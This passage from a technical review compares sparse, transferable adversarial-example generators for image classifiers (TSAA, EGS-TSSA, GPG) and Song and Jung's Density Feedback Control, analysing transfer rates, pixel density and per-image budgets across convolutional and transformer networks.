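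He and colleagues ran no random-pixel control to test this, but Modas and colleagues' control allows a rough estimate. If its rates grew in proportion to the number of changed pixels, random dots at TSAA's density would fool VGG-16 on about 47% of photographs and DenseNet-161 on about 23%. TSAA's rates are about twice as high. The true random rates are probably lower, since PGD0 changed slightly more pixels on He and colleagues' photographs and fooled VGG-16 on only 23.60%.

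So TSAA's advantage doesn't come from the number of dots, but it could still come from a pattern that depends little on the individual photograph. One test would be to add each photograph's perturbation to a different photograph. If VGG-16 still mislabelled about 80% of the results, the generator would have learned something close to a single perturbation for all images.

### One perturbation for every photograph

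A single sparse perturbation can work on many photographs and networks. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* fits one to just 256 photographs. It searches for the perturbation that most disturbs a hidden layer of the source network, on the assumption that the disturbance will spread to the output. The search repeatedly passes a candidate perturbation through a linear approximation of the layer and back, keeping only the strongest entries each time. It gradually keeps fewer entries until 5% of the pixels remain, each of which may change across the full colour scale.

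The study counts any change of label as a success. The table gives some of its results, in percent:

| Source | White-box rate | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | Inception-v3 | ViT-Base | EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.22 | 76.74 | 75.82 | 41.02 | 29.81 | source |
| DeiT-Base | 43.37 | 75.97 | 75.36 | 51.32 | 31.20 | 10.64 |
| ViT-Base | 52.50 | 98.28 | 77.27 | 63.72 | source | 10.19 |
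| Inception-v3 | 85.04 | 98.01 | 93.94 | source | 58.31 | 14.65 |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.11 | 83.90 | source | 55.31 | 17.29 | 8.88 |

The perturbation built on EfficientNet-B3 fools ResNet-101 five times as often as it fools EfficientNet-B3. The one built on Inception-v3 fools ViT-Base more often than the one built on ViT-Base does. As with TSAA, a perturbation can often fool a target without often fooling its source, and here the perturbation doesn't depend on the photograph it is added to.

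The universal perturbation changes about eleven times as many pixels as TSAA does at ε = 255, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the same study found that on ResNet-101, changing 0.37% of the pixels was enough to match a dense universal attack, fooling the network on about half of the photographs. This was a white-box test, but the density is below TSAA's 0.46%. Much of TSAA's effect may plausibly come from a general pattern, and the rest from adapting that pattern to each photograph.

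### Does training on many images reduce overfitting?

He et al. attribute TSAA's transfer to the amount of training data. Their evidence is the earlier comparison with generators fitted to one photograph each, which fooled the source model more often but had transfer rates 20 to 23 points lower on each target model.

This is good evidence that training on many photographs helps, because the architecture and density were nearly the same. But that training explains only part of TSAA's lead over GreedyFool. Even the single-image generators beat GreedyFool with κ = 15 on all three targets while changing fewer pixels. Their lead is 59% as large as TSAA's on ResNet-50, 66% on VGG-16 and 33% on DenseNet-161.

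The remaining lead must come from something the two kinds of generator share. One candidate is their convolutional design, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image and may favour repeated patterns over isolated pixels chosen for one network's quirks. He et al. didn't test other designs, such as optimising the scores and colour changes directly with the same loss.

An attack can also overfit to both the photograph and the source network. Training a generator on more photographs reduces overfitting to individual photographs. It reduces overfitting to the source network only where that network's peculiarities differ between photographs, because the generator is trained against only that network. If Inception-v3 had a weakness on every photograph, a generator trained on a million of them would be just as likely to exploit it.

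### Sparse and dense generators

Earlier generators made dense perturbations. He and colleagues compared TSAA with two of them, GAP (2018) and cross-domain perturbations (2019), using Inception-v3 as the source and ε = 10. They trained TSAA with four values of the sparsity weight λ:

| Generator | Density (%) | White-box rate (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | DenseNet-161 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
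| Cross-domain perturbations | 99.91 | 98.10 | 88.96 | 95.86 | 83.76 |
| GAP | 98.98 | 91.62 | 82.42 | 86.26 | 72.14 |
| TSAA, λ = 0.000005 | 39.26 | 99.06 | 86.84 | 90.54 | 76.82 |
| TSAA, λ = 0.00001 | 27.54 | 97.82 | 70.90 | 75.82 | 54.34 |
| TSAA, λ = 0.0001 | 14.47 | 87.72 | 45.32 | 50.38 | 28.98 |
| TSAA, λ = 0.0002 | 7.98 | 71.36 | 32.82 | 36.00 | 20.60 |

They conclude that dense attacks change many pixels unnecessarily, and that sparse examples can transfer as well as dense ones. The first row for TSAA supports this. There, TSAA changes 39% of the pixels, beats GAP on every target, and comes within seven points of the other dense generator. But 39% is still about 35,000 pixels per image, and transfer falls quickly at lower densities.

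When density falls from 39.26% to 27.54%, the white-box rate drops by only 1.2 points, while transfer drops by 15 to 22 points. The roughly 10,000 pixels removed add little to the attack's success on Inception-v3 but much more to its success on the other networks. An attacker who prunes pixels by checking only the source model will therefore lose transfer without noticing, as happens in GreedyFool's reducing stage in the six-pixel example.

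In this sweep, transfer again rises with the number of pixels, this time with κ fixed at 0. The sweep still doesn't separate the effect of pixel count from that of the margin, because a generator less constrained in how many pixels it changes may also push images further past the source model's decision boundary.

The sweep also shows that the sparsity weight λ is hard to set. Raising it tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, roughly halves the density, and doubling it from there nearly halves the density again.

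### Important regions and borrowed gradients

Ming and colleagues extended TSAA in 2024 by restricting where it can change pixels. To find the parts of the image that matter most to the source's classification, their attack, EGS-TSSA, takes the output of one of the source's intermediate layers, weights each channel by its gradient, sums the channels and enlarges the result to the size of the image. It then divides the image into squares, 8×8 pixels for ResNet-50 and 13×13 for Inception-v3, and changes pixels only inside the 60% of squares with the highest scores.

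Training has two stages, because a sparsity penalty applied from the start sometimes removed the perturbation altogether. The first stage omits this penalty, and the generator looks for vulnerable positions with mild guidance from the squares. The second stage adds the penalty and strengthens the guidance. The margin κ is again 0. The restriction also applies when the attacker uses the finished generator, which is one reason the generator takes about twice as long as TSAA, though still only about 0.01 seconds per image.

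In the better of its two variants, EGS-TSSA raised mean transfer over the three convolutional targets in every setting:

| ε | Source | TSAA, mean transfer (%) | EGS-TSSA, mean transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | Inception-v3 | 65.31 | 67.20 |
| 255 | ResNet-50 | 57.35 | 62.05 |
| 10 | Inception-v3 | 41.56 | 47.95 |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 33.29 | 39.10 |

Ming and colleagues' rates for the older attacks match He and colleagues' to the last digit, so they aren't independent confirmation. The new attack beats wide-margin GreedyFool in all twelve comparisons, including the two that TSAA lost. At ε = 255, it raises the ResNet-50-to-Inception-v3 transfer rate from 25.90% to 41.62%. The difference in image size, which He and colleagues blamed for TSAA's weak result, can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to both generators.

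The restriction doesn't help everywhere. With ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 10, transfer to VGG-16 rises from 39.48% to 57.66%, but transfer to DenseNet-161 falls from 51.18% to 44.86%. Mean transfer to four vision transformers at ε = 255 rises only from 16.40% to 18.44% with Inception-v3 as the source and from 11.43% to 14.08% with ResNet-50. Ming and colleagues suggest that transferable perturbations have a continuous structure, which transformers may break up when they cut the image into patches.

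The largest improvement is in targeted attacks. When He and colleagues trained TSAA on Inception-v3 to produce the label "bubble", VGG-16 gave that label to 9.08% of the images. With EGS-TSSA the rate was 53.72%, almost equal to the white-box rate of 54.34%. Both studies ran this test at ε = 255, which can fill a photograph with bright specks that VGG-16 may classify as bubbles regardless of which network the attack was trained on. The improvement may not extend to other target classes. With "vulture" as the target, TSAA succeeded on 34.28% of images on the source network but on at most 0.40% on any other network, and Ming and colleagues' main comparison uses only "bubble".

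The third generator, GPG, comes from a 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues on "gradient perturbation guidance". According to Song and Jung, its training encourages the first decoder to make colour changes that resemble the dense perturbations PGD produces for particular classes. The generator still chooses the pixels through a mask. All the GPG results here come from Song and Jung's own training runs, which follow Jiang and colleagues' procedure.

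### Adjusting the sparsity weight during training

To reach a chosen density with any of these generators, the researcher has to guess λ, train the generator, measure the density and adjust λ. Song and Jung automate this with Density Feedback Control (DFC), which changes λ after every epoch (a full pass through the training photographs) and leaves the generator and its loss as they are.

Let ρ be the mean density during the epoch and ρ* the target density. DFC first computes the relative error, then a step v, and finally the new weight:

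error = (ρ − ρ*)/ρ*

new v = (1 − c) × old v + g × error

new λ = max(0, old λ + new v)

Here g is the feedback gain, which sets how strongly λ responds to the error. Song and Jung write it as κ, but it is unrelated to the confidence margin. They set it to the starting value of λ rounded down to a power of ten. The damping c, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the previous step carries over, with none carried over when c = 1.

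For GPG, λ starts at 0.0001, so g is also 0.0001. The main tests use c = 0.5. If the target density is 10% and the first controlled epoch has a mean density of 30%, the error is 2. The step is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002, so λ rises to 0.0003. The table continues this example with invented densities and gives v and λ in units of 0.0001.

| Epoch | Density (%) | Error | v | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
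| 2 | 12 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.45 | 3.85 |

In the second epoch the density is close to the target, but λ keeps rising because half of the earlier step carries over. The density then falls too low, and λ doesn't start to fall until the fourth epoch. Song and Jung's real GPG run behaved similarly. Its density dropped to about 4%, returned to 10% over the next few epochs and ended at 10.82%.

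DFC deliberately tightens faster than it relaxes, because the error it corrects is bounded unevenly. Density can't fall below zero, so the error is never less than −1, but with a 10% target it can reach 9.

### What feedback control changes

Song and Jung trained each generator on ResNet-50 for 15 epochs at ε = 10, with and without DFC. Arrows in the table go from the result with the fixed schedule to the result with DFC.

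| Generator | Density (%) | White-box rate (%) | Mean transfer, convolutional (%) | Mean transfer, transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA | 10.86 → 9.99 | 75.41 → 84.63 | 25.23 → 40.83 | 7.48 → 12.65 |
| GPG | 11.69 → 10.82 | 80.67 → 83.12 | 32.99 → 42.09 | 9.08 → 13.45 |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22 → 10.89 | 76.81 → 87.54 | 29.24 → 29.54 | 8.87 → 8.47 |

Even without DFC, every generator fools each of the ten targets more often than GreedyFool with κ = 30 does, although GreedyFool changes 12.72% of the pixels. The targets include Inception-v3, which TSAA fooled less often than GreedyFool did in He and colleagues' test. TSAA and GPG with DFC transfer to convolutional networks, on average, more than two and a half times as often as GreedyFool. Transfer to the transformers remains low, at about 13%.

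The averages hide large differences between targets:

| Target | TSAA (%) | GPG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 | 32.30 → 75.33 | 54.73 → 73.75 |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.71 → 59.13 | 35.80 → 62.90 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 12.22 → 19.15 | 13.50 → 22.41 |
| VGG-16 | 39.45 → 38.60 | 42.49 → 37.89 |
| Inception-v3 | 13.47 → 11.92 | 18.44 → 13.52 |
| TNT-Small | 7.21 → 19.20 | 10.49 → 23.58 |
| ViT-Small | 9.77 → 16.22 | 8.78 → 16.81 |
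| DeiT-Small | 4.68 → 9.95 | 5.60 → 9.64 |
| Twins-Small | 7.66 → 10.41 | 11.12 → 9.70 |
| Swin-Tiny | 8.06 → 7.48 | 9.43 → 7.49 |

Nearly all of the improvement on convolutional networks comes from Wide ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, the two most similar to the source. On the other three, TSAA's mean rises only from 21.7% to 23.2%, and GPG's stays at about 25%. The generators may learn to exploit features that ResNet-50 shares with similar networks, although that wouldn't explain why transfer to TNT-Small more than doubles.

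Part of the gain may also come from a weak baseline. When He and colleagues trained TSAA on the same source, with the same amplitude limit and nearly the same density, it fooled DenseNet-161 on 51.18% of photographs. Song and Jung's version with a fixed schedule reached 28.71%, although the two studies' results on VGG-16 agree to within 0.1 points. DFC's 59.13% on DenseNet-161 is therefore about 30 points above Song and Jung's baseline but only 8 points above the older result. The studies used different photographs and training schedules, which may explain the discrepancy, but a generator's transfer to one network may also vary a lot between training runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would measure that variation.

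DFC doesn't help EGS-TSSA, and Song and Jung trace this to the restriction that EGS-TSSA can change pixels only within certain squares. For each of epochs 7 to 14, they took the generators trained with and without DFC, removed the restriction and added back the pixels that each had dropped since the previous epoch. On average, the generator trained with DFC then transferred better, at 25.36% compared with 22.44%. With the restriction back in place, the figures were 16.74% and 17.19%, because the useful positions that DFC had found were outside the permitted squares.

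#### Restored pixels and random ones

Song and Jung also compared restoring dropped pixels with adding random ones, which helps show whether extra pixels alone improve transfer. A generator replaces much of its mask in every epoch. For GPG with the fixed schedule, 31% to 44% of the changed pixels drop out each time. Song and Jung restored these pixels in one set of examples and switched on the same number of randomly chosen pixels in another. The generator's first decoder supplied the colours for both sets.

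| GPG after the final epoch | Pixels added (% of the image) | Restoring dropped pixels (points) | Adding random pixels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 4.37 | +6.33 | +0.90 |
| DFC, c = 0.5 | 6.09 | +3.30 | −0.49 |

The figures are changes in mean transfer over the ten targets. Under the fixed schedule, random pixels raised the density by more than a third but added less than one point of transfer. With DFC, they slightly reduced transfer. So at ε = 10, the position of the extra pixels matters far more than their number.

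This resembles the padding experiment proposed earlier for GreedyFool, but it isn't a full random-pixel control, because the original perturbation stays in place. The random pixels also took their colours from the generator's output at positions outside its mask, where training did little to make the colours effective. Brighter random pixels might have a larger effect.

Song and Jung argue that the fixed schedule loses transfer because it discards good pixels and never recovers them. When they raised λ near the end to cut GPG's density from 15.4% to 12.0%, mean transfer fell from 24.65% to 19.93%. DFC reduces the density early, then lets the generator add pixels again while λ falls. By the eleventh epoch, GPG with DFC changed 9.91% of the pixels and transferred at 27.08%, while GPG with the fixed schedule changed 15.26% and transferred at 23.22%.

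### Ten percent on average or in every image?

A mean density of 10% allows a generator to change 4% of one photograph and 16% of the next. PGD0 and sPGD can't do this, because their pixel budget applies to each photograph. Song and Jung therefore ran a stricter test in which an example counted as a success only if it fooled the target and stayed within the budget. They averaged the results over all ten targets:

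| Attack | At most 10% of pixels | At most 11% | At most 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 12.82 | 13.12 | 13.65 |
| sPGD, unprojected | 13.60 | 14.25 | 14.81 |
| TSAA | 6.41 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| GPG | 7.95 | 10.81 | 13.51 |
| EGS-TSSA | 9.48 | 11.57 | 13.43 |
| TSAA with DFC | 15.72 | 19.25 | 22.19 |
| GPG with DFC | 13.74 | 16.82 | 19.63 |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 8.96 | 11.16 | 13.30 |

With a 10% limit, the generators trained on fixed schedules drop from first place to last. Over 60% of TSAA's and GPG's examples exceed the limit, which disqualifies them even if they fool the target. Of the 37.40% of TSAA's examples that stay within the limit, about 17% fool the target. That is close to TSAA's mean of 16.4% without any limit, so the examples within the limit are no weaker than the rest.

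DFC puts TSAA back in the lead by about two points at the 10% limit. GPG leads sPGD by 0.14 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful because the sPGD result comes from 5,000 photographs. Both lead clearly at 12%.

Song and Jung divided the improvement at the 10% limit into two parts, one from bringing more examples within the budget and one from fooling the target more often on the same photographs. The first part was 3.79 points for TSAA and 2.60 for GPG, and the second was 5.52 for TSAA and 3.19 for GPG. The gain therefore doesn't come only from having more examples within the budget, although DFC also benefits from ending at a lower mean density than the fixed schedule.

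Disqualifying every example above the limit may be a stricter test than a real attacker would face. The generator scores each pixel before applying the threshold, so an attacker could change only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each photograph and restore the others. This would reduce transfer, but probably by less than discarding the example. Song and Jung don't report such a test. They also leave GreedyFool and SparseFool out of the comparison, so nobody has shown how generators and wide-margin attacks compare under a strict limit on each image.

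Song and Jung list several limits of their study. They tested one source model, one dataset and one target density, and their account of what happens during training is based on a single seed of GPG. They had to halve TSAA's starting λ because the default removed every changed pixel after the first epochs. DFC controls only the mean density, so even with DFC, TSAA's mean transfer over the ten targets falls from 26.7% to 15.7% under the 10% limit. They suggest basing the feedback on an upper quantile of the densities, such as the 90th percentile, instead of the mean.
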